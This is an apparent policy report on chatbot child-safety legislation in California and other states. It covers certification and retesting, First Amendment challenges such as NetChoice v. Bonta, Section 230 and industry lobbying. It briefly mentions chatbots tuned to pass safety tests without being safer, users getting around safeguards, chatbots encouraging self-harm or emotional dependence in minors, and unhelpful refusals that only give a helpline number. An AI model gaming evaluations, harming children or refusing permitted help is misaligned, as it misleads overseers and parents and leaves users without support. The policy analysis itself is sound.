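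The toy law had a similar problem. In early 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission postponed enforcement of many of the law's testing and certification rules for a year, because it hadn't finished the detailed requirements and companies didn't know how to comply. It later extended some of the delays. Laboratories that test toys had already existed for years, but very few organizations have experience testing how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

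Five is only a minimum, and steady fees would attract more evaluators. California's plans to register AI auditors and designate verification organizations might also help. But a state should probably begin with companion chatbots and major new models, and add other products as the number of evaluators grows.

States would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. The institute's bill doesn't recognize certificates from elsewhere, so if ten states adopted it, Pip might need ten evaluations, each with its own pass mark. The SAFE KIDS Act would accept a comparable audit under another law, and a state certification law could do the same.

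### Retesting after every update

Under the institute's bill, a change to either a chatbot or its underlying model could trigger retesting. A chatbot company may change its product many times a year. If OpenAI updated a model that 300 other companies used in their apps, all 300 might also need a new evaluation.

As under Adam's Law, the rule could also delay an urgent fix. The bill requires an evaluation "upon" a substantive change, so it is unclear whether Pip's maker could switch on a new safety filter before the evaluation.

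Exempting updates would be a mistake because they can make a chatbot worse, but the depth of the test could depend on the size of the change. A new model or a new kind of memory would need a full evaluation before release, while a small edit to the instructions would need only an automated test, which might take hours. A company could make an urgent safety repair immediately and have it tested afterwards.

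A toymaker that buys tested paint can generally rely on the supplier's results and test only the rest of the toy. Similarly, one evaluator could test OpenAI's model thoroughly, and evaluators of the 300 apps could concentrate on what each company had added. They would still have to talk to each finished chatbot, because a few lines of instructions can greatly change how a model responds to a teenager.

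### Passing without being safe

A certified chatbot could still harm a child, since no affordable test can reproduce every long relationship a child might have with a chatbot. Parents might trust the certificate too much. Companies could also train their chatbots to do well on the test without making them safer in other conversations.

The institute's bill deals with part of this problem. Evaluators do their own adversarial testing, and a certificate is no defence if the chatbot injures someone, so companies have a reason to look for dangers the test might miss. But the bill requires publication of the evaluation reports, with no exception for confidential test material. If a report included the conversations Pip failed, other companies could train their chatbots on them, and users could copy the methods that got around its safeguards. The agency should publish the scores and the types of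 failure but keep some of the scenarios secret.

Parents can be falsely reassured without certification, too. They already have to rely on company promises, such as the OpenAI alerts that failed in Common Sense Media's tests. A certificate based on a published test would give them better evidence, particularly if it stated what the evaluator hadn't tested.

### Keeping useful chatbots available to minors

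The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues against bans such as the GUARD Act in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It says teenagers could lose something useful if companies decided that serving them was too much trouble. It points out that chatbots are available at any hour, including in rural areas with few mental-health professionals, and that some teenagers have questions about sexuality or health that they don't feel safe asking at home.

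ITIF also argues that a duty of care is too vague. A company that can't tell what counts as harm may block helpful conversations about suicide or eating disorders to avoid being sued. Clear standards could reduce this problem, because a company would know which replies had to change. But the institute's bill adds a duty of care and strict liability to its standards, so even a company with a certified chatbot would have a reason to make it avoid difficult subjects. A state that wanted chatbots to keep talking to distressed teenagers could let courts treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care, without making it a complete defence.

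Adults could also lose access under the institute's bill. The bill covers every chatbot offered to the general public, so a company couldn't avoid certification just by telling minors to stay away. An accountant, for example, might have to wait for a better model because it gave 13-year-olds bad advice about dieting. A state could avoid most of this problem by letting companies release uncertified chatbots to adults whose ages they had checked, but ITIF objects to general age checks because they can expose adults' personal information.

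ITIF would rather rely on parental controls, optional signals from a child's device, digital literacy and industry standards. These would cost less and leave more choices to families. But parental controls work best when parents know what their children are doing online, and most of the young people who ask chatbots for mental-health advice have told nobody that they do. Industry standards haven't prevented the failures that outside testers keep finding.

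Even ITIF supports testing in one area, mental-health chatbots. It praises a Utah law's call for tests to ensure that a chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Utah doesn't make this testing a condition of release, but a company that follows the law's safety policy, which includes the testing, gains a defence against certain claims. This approach would keep more products available than certification would, but a company could skip the tests if it were willing to go without the defence.

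Certification standards could also directly protect a chatbot's usefulness by penalizing unhelpful refusals. The evaluator could include test cases in which a 15-year-old wants to understand a friend's eating disorder, or is sad after a breakup but in no danger, and fail Pip if it only gave a helpline number.

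## Can government lawfully compel these tests?

Government can probably require tests that measure specific dangers, but its legal position is weaker when it requires a company to give its opinions about harmful content. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a law requiring tests or risk assessments for chatbots, so the closest guidance comes from cases about other online services. Companies in those cases have relied mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech.

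Much of the dispute over mandatory testing is about whether a chatbot is more like a toy or a novel. The government can make a toymaker test a doll for lead because neither the doll nor the lead is speech, but it could not make a publisher test a novel on simulated teenagers before printing it.

### When a chatbot's output counts as speech

The First Amendment protects some of what software produces. In 2011 the Supreme Court treated violent video games as speech and struck down a California ban on selling them to minors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects social media companies' editorial decisions, even when an algorithm carries them out. In both cases, people chose what to convey when they wrote the game or the rules the algorithm enforced.

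A chatbot's reply is less closely tied to any person's choice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody* that protection may weaken as an AI system makes more decisions itself. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection go further, quoting the law professor Cass Sunstein to argue that the government can stop an AI that is "operating on its own". They also cite an article by Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who note that people who carefully shape a model's output to reflect their own views may be speaking through it.

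By this reasoning, OpenAI's written policy on how to answer a suicidal teenager has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a dangerous reply that nobody at the company wanted. That would make a testing law easier to defend, because tests mostly look for unwanted replies. But users have rights too, so a 16-year-old may be entitled to read a chatbot's answer about contraception even if the chatbot has nothing of its own to express.

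Judge Anne Conway considered both arguments in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her son's death. She allowed the company to raise its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. Conway left that question open, although the committee's staff describe her ruling as a rejection of the company's First Amendment defence. The case settled before an appeals court could decide the question, and her ruling doesn't bind other judges. Companies are making similar arguments in other cases, and the staff cited no authoritative ruling as of July 2026.

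### When a required report counts as speech

Requiring a company to write a risk assessment raises a First Amendment question even if chatbot replies are not protected speech, because the company's employees have to write the assessment. The right to speak includes a right not to speak, and courts apply it to businesses as well as individuals.

How closely a court examines a required statement depends on what the company has to say. Courts are lenient if a law requires purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service, such as the fee terms in a lawyer's advertisement. If a law requires a company to give opinions on controversial subjects, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail that test.

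A risk assessment can easily contain both facts and controversial opinions. An assessment of Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot, could include the fact that Pip gave a crisis number in 194 of 200 test conversations, along with a controversial opinion about whether its answers about religion could severely distress a 14-year-old.

### *NetChoice v. Bonta*

The closest precedent concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess it. The assessment had to address eight questions where they applied. Several concerned exposure to harmful people or material, including "harmful, or potentially harmful, content", and others concerned features that prolong use and the collection of sensitive data. The business then had to plan how to reduce or eliminate the risks before children could use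 the service, and give the assessment to the attorney general on request.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. In September 2023 a district judge blocked the whole law. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, lifted most of that order but kept the assessment requirement blocked.

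Writing for the court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith reasoned that a business can't assess the risk that children will see harmful content without first deciding which content is harmful (Smith (2024)). California had offered the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material on the subject. Smith replied that to assess that risk, the company would have to give its opinion on which material about eating disorders harms children. The law also required companies to act on these opinions, which in the court's view turned the companies into censors for the state.

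California pointed out that the assessments were confidential, but the court held that compelled speech can violate the First Amendment even if only the government receives it. It applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters, educating families and enforcing existing criminal laws.

The opinion did not rule out narrower laws. Smith wrote that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" might not create a problem. In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether California could require an assessment limited to data collection or to features that prolong use.

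The rest of the case has gone better for California:

- In March 2025 the district judge blocked the entire law again, finding that its definition of covered businesses depended on the content they offered.
- In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order. Smith (2026), in the second *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* opinion, faulted NetChoice for not showing how the law applied to the full range of businesses, which might include ride-hailing and payment apps. The court also lifted the block on age estimation.
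- The same ruling kept the block on rules about children's data and manipulative design, because phrases such as "materially detrimental" were too vague. They could cover anything from financial exploitation to hurt feelings.

The assessment was not at issue in the 2026 appeal and remained blocked. The case then returned to the district court, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). All these rulings concern preliminary injunctions, so the judges were deciding what NetChoice was likely to prove, not issuing a final judgment.

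### *X Corp. v. Bonta*

Less than three weeks after the 2024 ruling, the Ninth Circuit decided a challenge by X, formerly Twitter, to a California law. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state defended this as a transparency measure. The court held that the reports would force companies to reveal their opinions on contentious issues, applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting rules.

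X could have obeyed that law without removing any posts, so the case shows that a reporting duty can fail in court even when the company doesn't have to change its product. But the required reports covered some of the most politically divisive subjects in the country. Few people would defend a chatbot that encourages a 13-year-old to starve herself, so a court might find a report on that risk much less controversial.

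### Adam's Law, clause by clause

Adam's Law regulates both what a chatbot writes and how the product works. The table uses the enacted text published by CalMatters.

| Clause | Design or content? | Who sees the result? | How it might matter in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of evaluations of each covered harm | Both | The company, and the auditor if there is one | Most like the blocked assessment where the harm comes from replies; measured results are safer than opinions |
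| Methods, benchmarks and experts consulted | Neither; describes the company's research | Same | Mostly factual |
| Reasonable measures against the risks identified | Both | Same | Easier to defend if the company can limit memory than if it must block subjects |
| Measures to prevent 14 behaviours | Mostly content | The public gets a general description | Strict scrutiny is likely if replies are protected speech |
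| Limits on memory, notifications and time | Design | The public gets a general description | Probably the safest part for the state |
| Child safety policy | Both | The public | Vulnerable under *X Corp.* if it requires opinions, but safer if it describes features |
| Audit | Both | Summaries go to the attorney general and the public; the attorney general can get the full report for cause | Factual findings are safer than judgments about harmful content |

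The biggest difference from the design code is that Adam's Law has a company assess the replies of a product it sells, whereas the code required social media companies to judge other people's posts, videos and articles. This makes the assessment under Adam's Law look more like ordinary product testing, although the 2024 ruling also objected to compelling a company to give opinions about its own services.

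Adam's Law also defines harm more specifically than the design code did. It names four kinds of harm, including physical and financial harm, whereas the design code referred to "material detriment" and potentially harmful content. Its "reasonable child" standard for emotional harm should also help the state in court, because in the 2026 ruling the court criticized the design code for making companies liable for their effect on any single child. Other phrases remain vague. For example, a company can't easily tell when praise becomes "excessive".

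Keeping the risk assessments confidential probably won't save the clause. The state could argue that they are private business records, like safety logs, because companies don't have to publish or file them. But in its 2024 opinion, the court objected to making businesses create the reports "in the first place". Confidentiality may even hurt the state's case, since the court noted that confidential reports do less to inform the public.

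Unlike the design code, Adam's Law also has a severability clause, under which courts should keep the valid parts if they strike down others. If a court blocked the assessment, it would probably also block the duty to reduce the risks identified in it, but the limits on memory and time could remain in force.

*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, applied First Amendment tests to the notices and advertising rules. It didn't discuss whether the state could compel a risk assessment, so it gives courts little help on that question.

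### The best argument on each side

A company's best argument is that most of a chatbot's potential harms come from its words. To assess emotional harm, the company must decide which words are harmful, and the Ninth Circuit has held that California probably can't require businesses to give such opinions. An honest answer about war, divorce or sexuality can badly upset a child, so a company facing penalties might make its chatbot avoid those subjects. NetChoice would also have less trouble than usual showing that the law is unconstitutional across its full range of uses, because the court found in 2024 that California's assessment duty raised the same problem for every business it covered.

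California's best argument is that it wants to find out whether a product injures children, not to object to ideas. The alternatives the court suggested in 2024 also look weaker for chatbots. Criminal law is hard to apply to a reply that no person wrote, and parents can't rely on safety features that nobody has tested, as the failed ChatGPT alerts showed. The state can also cite published tests and the deaths that families blame on chatbots.

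The Assembly committee's staff add that the bill mostly targets content that would probably bring criminal or civil liability if an adult said it to a child. This argument is strong for sexual conversations but weaker for suicide. Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, but Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide while keeping the ban on assisting it. The argument is weakest for flattery, since flattering a 14-year-old is not normally illegal.

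California's case seems likely to be strongest on physical harm and product design, and weakest on emotional harm. A court could uphold the assessment for the first two and block it for emotional harm, though it might prefer to block the whole clause and leave the legislature to write a narrower one.

### Would a real testing requirement be safer?

A law that required specific tests might be easier to defend than Adam's Law, even though it would demand more of companies. Suppose California required Pip's maker to run 500 conversations with simulated minors and count the replies that described a suicide method or proposed a sexual relationship. The company would report two numbers, but it wouldn't have to give an opinion about what harms children, because the state would already have chosen what to count.

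This fits the opening that the Ninth Circuit left for measuring certain risks. But a court could still call the test content-based, and the state would have to defend each category it chose. Suicide methods would be much easier to defend than "emotional dependence". A requirement to fix failures would need a separate defence, because it would restrict what the chatbot writes.

Certification is legally riskier because, if chatbot output is speech, a law that forbids release until an evaluator approves the product looks like a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that courts distrust most. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state requiring approval for films had to decide quickly and give exhibitors prompt access to a court. The Future of Life Institute's model bill could keep new chatbots off the market for months while an agency wrote its standards, so it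 would probably need major changes to meet those requirements. If chatbot output isn't speech, certification raises little more legal difficulty for chatbots than for toys.

### Does Section 230 protect chatbot companies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing an online platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. A forum, for example, usually isn't liable for a dangerous post that a teenager reads there.

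Section 230 probably doesn't cover a reply that a company's own chatbot wrote, because it doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. Its sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it shouldn't protect generative AI. No appeals court appears to have settled the question. A company would have a better defence if its chatbot copied a web page word for word, or if the harm came from a character description that another user wrote.

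Section 230 is a weak objection to testing even where it applies, because a company can test its own product without becoming liable for anyone else's post. In the design code case, the district judge found that NetChoice was unlikely to win on Section 230, partly because the parties had written too little about that argument.

### Challenges to chatbot laws

No lawsuit against a state chatbot law appears to have been reported by early December 2026. NetChoice has been challenging social media laws instead. On November 13 it sued New York over mandatory social media warnings, as Foster (2026) announced in *NetChoice Sues New York*. A court had already blocked a similar requirement in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports further suits against New York's SAFE for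 Kids Act and a Vermont law.

New York's chatbot law may be the easiest target, because it bans some replies outright, including personal opinions and flattery.

The result may also depend on where a company sues. States have recently won some important social media cases. The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a separate case with the same name, left most of California's law on addictive feeds in force. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in June 2026 on a law restricting minors' use of social media, according to Masnick and Gellis, who criticize the decision. Federal judges in New York don't have to follow either court. A federal challenge to Adam's Law would be heard within the Ninth Circuit, where the 2024 ruling on assessments is binding.

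## How has industry lobbying shaped the requirements?

Technology companies and their trade groups have won weaker chatbot rules in California, but the public record seldom shows who asked for a particular change. The clearest example is SB 243, the 2025 companion chatbot law. Legislators removed its third-party audit requirement during negotiations in which industry groups won significant concessions. Audits returned a year later in Adam's Law, but in a weaker form than first proposed.

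### Two rival bills in 2025

In September 2025 the California legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, relied mainly on disclosures and a suicide protocol. The much stricter AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with a child.

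AB 1064 would have made safety a condition of release. Before offering Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for ages 13 and over, its maker would have needed good reason to believe that Pip wouldn't do any of the things listed in the bill. The obvious way to establish this would have been to test Pip in long conversations with simulated minors.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1064, as did three technology trade groups: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes their arguments. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, wrote that almost any AI tool would fit the bill's definition of a companion, so the bill could discourage companies from making educational tools for children. CCIA's Aodhan Downey objected to "subjective"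 standards, including a restriction on chatbots that prioritize validating a user's beliefs over accuracy.

Kovacevich was right that the definition was broad, but a law limited to products sold as companions might not have covered Adam Raine's conversations, because he used ChatGPT, a general assistant. Downey's objection is harder to answer. A company can count how often its chatbot proposes a sexual relationship, but two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a sympathetic reply to a lonely teenager puts validation first.

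Industry groups also ran ads against AB 1064. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, spent more than $50,000 in three months on over 90 digital ads about California politics. It used more than two dozen of them to attack the bill, warning that it would "hurt classrooms". TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on ads against the bill.

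### How SB 243 lost its audits

Several industry groups initially opposed both SB 243 and AB 1064. According to Lima-Strong, some came to support SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064, particularly after winning concessions that relaxed SB 243's stricter requirements. CCIA called the amended bill "more of a reasonable and tailored approach", and Kovacevich called it workable. TechNet still had concerns, and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills, saying small companies couldn't easily absorb the cost of lawsuits.

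The child-safety groups Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for SB 243 shortly before the final vote. The Tech Oversight Project complained that amendments had removed the audits, delayed some requirements and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. The pediatricians warned that the weakened bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected.

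This is good evidence that lobbying weakened SB 243 as a whole, but weaker evidence that it led to the removal of the audits, because Lima-Strong doesn't identify who asked for that change. Two people briefed on the talks said the late amendments were made in consultation with Newsom's office, so the governor's staff may have wanted some of them. Padilla defended the compromise, arguing that a bill protects nobody unless it becomes law.

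### What each side disclosed

The table lists what six groups reported spending to lobby the California legislature in the first half of 2025. Lima-Strong compiled the figures from state filings.

| Group | Position on AB 1064 | Lobbying, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Against | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Against | $40,000 |
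| Common Sense Media | For | Over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | For | $1,500 |

The four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two child-safety groups. But each total covers all the bills a group worked on, and the amount spent on chatbot lobbying can't be separated out. The totals also exclude the summer, when lobbying on the two bills was probably heaviest, and any direct spending by companies such as Google and Meta.

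Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" for the defeat of AB 1064. The amounts in the table total about half a million dollars and, even with the ads, don't establish that claim, though it could be true once the missing spending is added.

Child-safety groups have wealthy supporters too. The Tech Oversight Project receives money from philanthropic organizations including the Omidyar Network, which later supported California's bills on AI auditors and verification organizations. Lima-Strong's article discloses that the Omidyar Network also gives grants to its publisher, Tech Policy Press. Advocates also had access to the governor's household. In August 2025 his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, called regulation "essential" when she appeared with Bauer-Kahan at an event hosted by Common Sense Media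 and Tech Oversight California.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he called the interactions AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely, and promised to work with the legislature on another bill in 2026.

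His concern had some basis in the bill's wording. If Pip encouraged self-harm in 1 of every 2,000 risky conversations, a strict reading would have kept it away from minors, however much good it did in the other 1,999. A court might have read "foreseeably capable" more leniently, but a cautious company might have blocked minors without waiting for a ruling. Bauer-Kahan disagreed, saying in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill targeted the most harmful features, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools.

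Connecticut has since adopted a similar standard, which takes effect in 2027. If companies there close their chatbots to minors, Newsom's prediction will seem much more plausible than it does now.

Lima-Strong observed in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) that Newsom's reasons closely resembled the industry's. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked him for the veto and said the bill had threatened students' access to learning tools. Bauer-Kahan accused him of siding with "Big Tech". The resemblance suggests that the industry's case persuaded him, or at least gave him useful arguments, but it doesn't prove that he would have signed the bill without the lobbying against it. He had also heard from the bill's supporters, including the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

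### A ballot measure written with OpenAI

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, filed a ballot measure nine days after the veto. The measure would have let it bypass the legislature and the governor. According to Ballotpedia, it would have barred minors from certain chatbots, set damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media, and banned smartphones during the school day.

CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI filed a rival measure that mostly repeated existing law. Each measure provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure by winning more "yes" votes for its own, even if voters approved both.

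On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*). Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author of the joint text, which would have required age assurance, restricted simulated romance and emotional manipulation, and given parents more control. It would also have banned targeted advertising and the sharing of children's data without parental consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

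Other child-safety groups objected to the measure's text and to how it was negotiated. In a letter to legislators described in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California argued that the measure protected children only from narrowly defined "severe harms" and left out mental or emotional distress caused by companion chatbots. They also feared that it would shield companies from existing California laws. John Bennett of CITED complained that Common Sense Media had excluded the groups it previously worked with when it negotiated with OpenAI. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the country's strongest law on AI and young people.

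The measure would also have been hard to change. California legislators can't amend a voter-approved measure without asking the voters again, unless the measure allows it. This one allowed amendments by a two-thirds vote with the governor's signature, but only if they were consistent with the measure. Bennett worried that legislators would be unable to respond to new dangers. The two-thirds threshold may have been a smaller obstacle than he feared, since Adam's Law later passed both chambers with well over two-thirds support. The consistency rule could have caused more trouble, because a company might have argued in court that a new testing requirement departed from the measure's purpose.

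OpenAI and Common Sense Media gave up the measure in stages:

- On February 12, 2026, Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go through with it.
- In March, EPIC (2026) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully, arguing that it limited families' right to sue and let companies write their own rules.
- In April, the campaign was paused but its committee remained open, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026).
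- By July, the committee's staff wrote that the two sponsors had halted the effort.

The measure still influenced the law that followed. The committee's staff wrote that both bills introduced in its place sought to build on its framework. OpenAI therefore helped negotiate the starting point for Adam's Law, and its role in that is better documented than any company's influence on the later amendments.

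### From the ballot to Adam's Law

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, 2026, five days after the statement from Fairplay and Encode AI. At first the bill stated only that the legislature intended to pass a law on chatbots and children's safety. He added the substance on March 25, according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The next day Common Sense Media endorsed the bill in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI Chatbots* (2026).

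Assemblymember Buffy Wicks carried AB 2023, a parallel bill to SB 1119, with Bauer-Kahan. The two bills stayed similar, though some details differed at times. The April version of AB 2023 gave companies 24 hours to alert a parent when a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, while the June version of SB 1119 gave them 12 hours. Under the enacted law, a company that identifies an imminent threat of self-harm can offer a direct link to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that AB 2023 passed the Assembly on May 26. However, it was SB 1119 that became Adam's Law.

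SB 1119 changed a great deal over the summer. The table compares the June 25 version, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it, with the enacted text published by CalMatters.

| Subject | June 2026 | Enacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess risks | By July 1, 2027, then every year | From July 1, 2027, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | Stricter for new chatbots, weaker for those that don't change |
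| What the assessment covers | Likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's vulnerabilities, data from actual use | Results of "any evaluation" of each harm, and the methods used | Weaker on content, stricter on explaining methods |
| Audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules | Every two years, starting by 2029; smaller companies exempt until 2032 | Weaker |
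| Rules for auditors | Written by the attorney general by 2028 | Mostly in a separate law, AB 1405 | Mixed |
| Who receives the audit | Attorney general gets the full report | Attorney general gets a summary, and the full report only for cause | Weaker |
| Public information on audits | Yearly report by the attorney general | Short summary by each company | Weaker |
| Outside researchers | Access to anonymized audit data | No such access | Weaker |
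| Push notifications to minors | Off during certain hours by default | Off at all hours by default | Stricter |
| Punitive damages | Expressly available to families and prosecutors | Not mentioned | Weaker |

The enacted law requires far fewer audits than the earlier proposal. Under that proposal, a chatbot released in 2027 would have gone through about five audits by the end of 2032 if the attorney general had adopted the rules at the January 2028 deadline. Under the enacted law, its operator must arrange two, unless a riskier update triggers an extra one. An operator with revenue below $500 million might have none, depending on how the law treats companies whose exemption has just ended.

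Removing the attorney general's yearly report also makes companies harder to compare. A state report could have shown, for instance, that six of ten companies had not tested their crisis protocols. Parents will have to rely on the companies' own summaries.

The table leaves out one of the most helpful changes for children. Under the enacted law, companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from, among other things, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, and claiming a special relationship with the child. None of these behaviours appears in the committee's summary of the June version. They resemble what Megan Garcia and other parents describe in their lawsuits.

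### Two amendments in August

Legislators made the most important changes on August 17 and August 28. The August 17 amendments made the bill stricter. They required a risk assessment before release, whereas a company could previously have launched a chatbot and assessed it in the next annual review. They also added a duty to ensure that a companion chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of covered harm to a minor. However, they removed the attorney general's yearly public report.

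The August 28 amendments kept the link to release but removed the duty to avoid unreasonable risk, eleven days after it was added. They also removed the punitive damages and the automatic filing of audit reports.

Losing that duty matters most when a company fails to look for a danger. Suppose Pip's maker tested for self-harm and sexual content but never considered dangerous viral challenges, and Pip then helped a 13-year-old attempt one. Under the August 17 version, the state could have argued that Pip posed an unreasonable risk, regardless of what the assessment covered. The enacted law requires measures only against the risks that the assessment identifies and a fixed list of behaviours, which doesn't mention such challenges. The state would have to argue that the assessment wasn't comprehensive or that some other protection was missing.

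A general duty might also have led companies to block useful conversations, as ITIF warns. But the August 17 version required an assessment as well as imposing the duty, so a company that had tested carefully would have had good evidence in its defence.

### Whose requests did legislators grant?

Three objections that industry groups had recorded by July match changes that legislators made in August.

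TechNet was concerned about overlap between SB 1119 and SB 243. The August 17 amendments deleted SB 243's separate duties toward users known to be minors, and of all the changes, this one most closely matches an industry request. The deletion is hard to object to in principle, since two sets of rules for the same users would have been confusing, but it also created the six-month gap in the rules on break reminders.

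The American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The enacted law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. This exemption, which does not appear in the committee's summary of the June version, helps the kind of company that the network represents, but not Google or Meta.

A coalition led by CalChamber opposed the bill unless its authors changed requirements it considered too prescriptive and burdensome. The authors reduced the burden by requiring audits every two years instead of every year, and they made the same change to companies' tests of their safety controls with children and parents.

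These matches make it likely that industry pressure had some effect, but the bill's published history doesn't show who requested the amendments. Other explanations are plausible. The Assembly's fiscal committee approved the bill on August 13, just before the first round of changes, and dropping the yearly report would have reduced work for the attorney general's office. Newsom's staff may also have asked for changes, as they did with SB 243, and he had already shown he would veto a bill he considered too broad.

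Child-safety groups also lobbied. Children Now and Encode supported the bill but wanted it strengthened, while the Children's Advocacy Institute, the Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy said they would support it if it was amended. These groups may have helped win the link to release or the longer list of prohibited behaviours, though the record doesn't show that either.

### Why OpenAI supported the final bill

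Within a year, OpenAI went from opposing AB 1064 to supporting Adam's Law. Its stated reason, quoted by Lecher, is that the law combines strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools. This is consistent with the industry's main objection to AB 1064, that teenagers might lose access altogether.

The law also suits OpenAI commercially. The company already had parental controls and published test scores for minors, so it could probably comply more cheaply than many competitors. The law still lets OpenAI decide whether its chatbots are safe enough to release, and it also binds rivals that had done less testing. This doesn't make OpenAI's support insincere, but a company's support or opposition is weak evidence of how strict or workable a law is.

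OpenAI's support also shows that a trade group's position isn't necessarily that of every member. TechNet, which includes OpenAI, was still raising concerns about SB 1119 in July. Neither Meta, also a TechNet member, nor Google, which helps fund the Chamber of Progress, appears to have published its own reasons for supporting or opposing the bill.

Google often lobbies in California without taking a public position. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) found that the company had registered to lobby on 17 bills that year but publicly stated its position on only one, which concerned online age verification. It also describes how Google organized opposition to a privacy bill behind the scenes. These tactics are legal, but they mean that legislators and parents may not know which company is behind an objection to a testing rule.

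### Google and the bills in other states

Google has been more visible in other states. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a recently passed Oregon bill, but had new provisions that would help companies:

- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. This could have excluded chatbots from Google and Meta, which build them into their other products.
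- The bills limited who could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.
- The special rules for minors applied only in narrow circumstances. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only minors who held an account.

The exemption for built-in chatbots is the hardest to justify on safety grounds. Pip's maker would have to follow the rules if Pip were a separate app, but the rules might not apply if a social media company put the same chatbot inside its messaging app, where more children would probably use it.

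Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on March 18. The bills' similar wording suggests somebody coordinated them, but it doesn't show that Google wrote them. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on particular provisions. The Chamber of Progress itself objected to the rules on minors, arguing that even Hawaii's could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data on users' behaviour.

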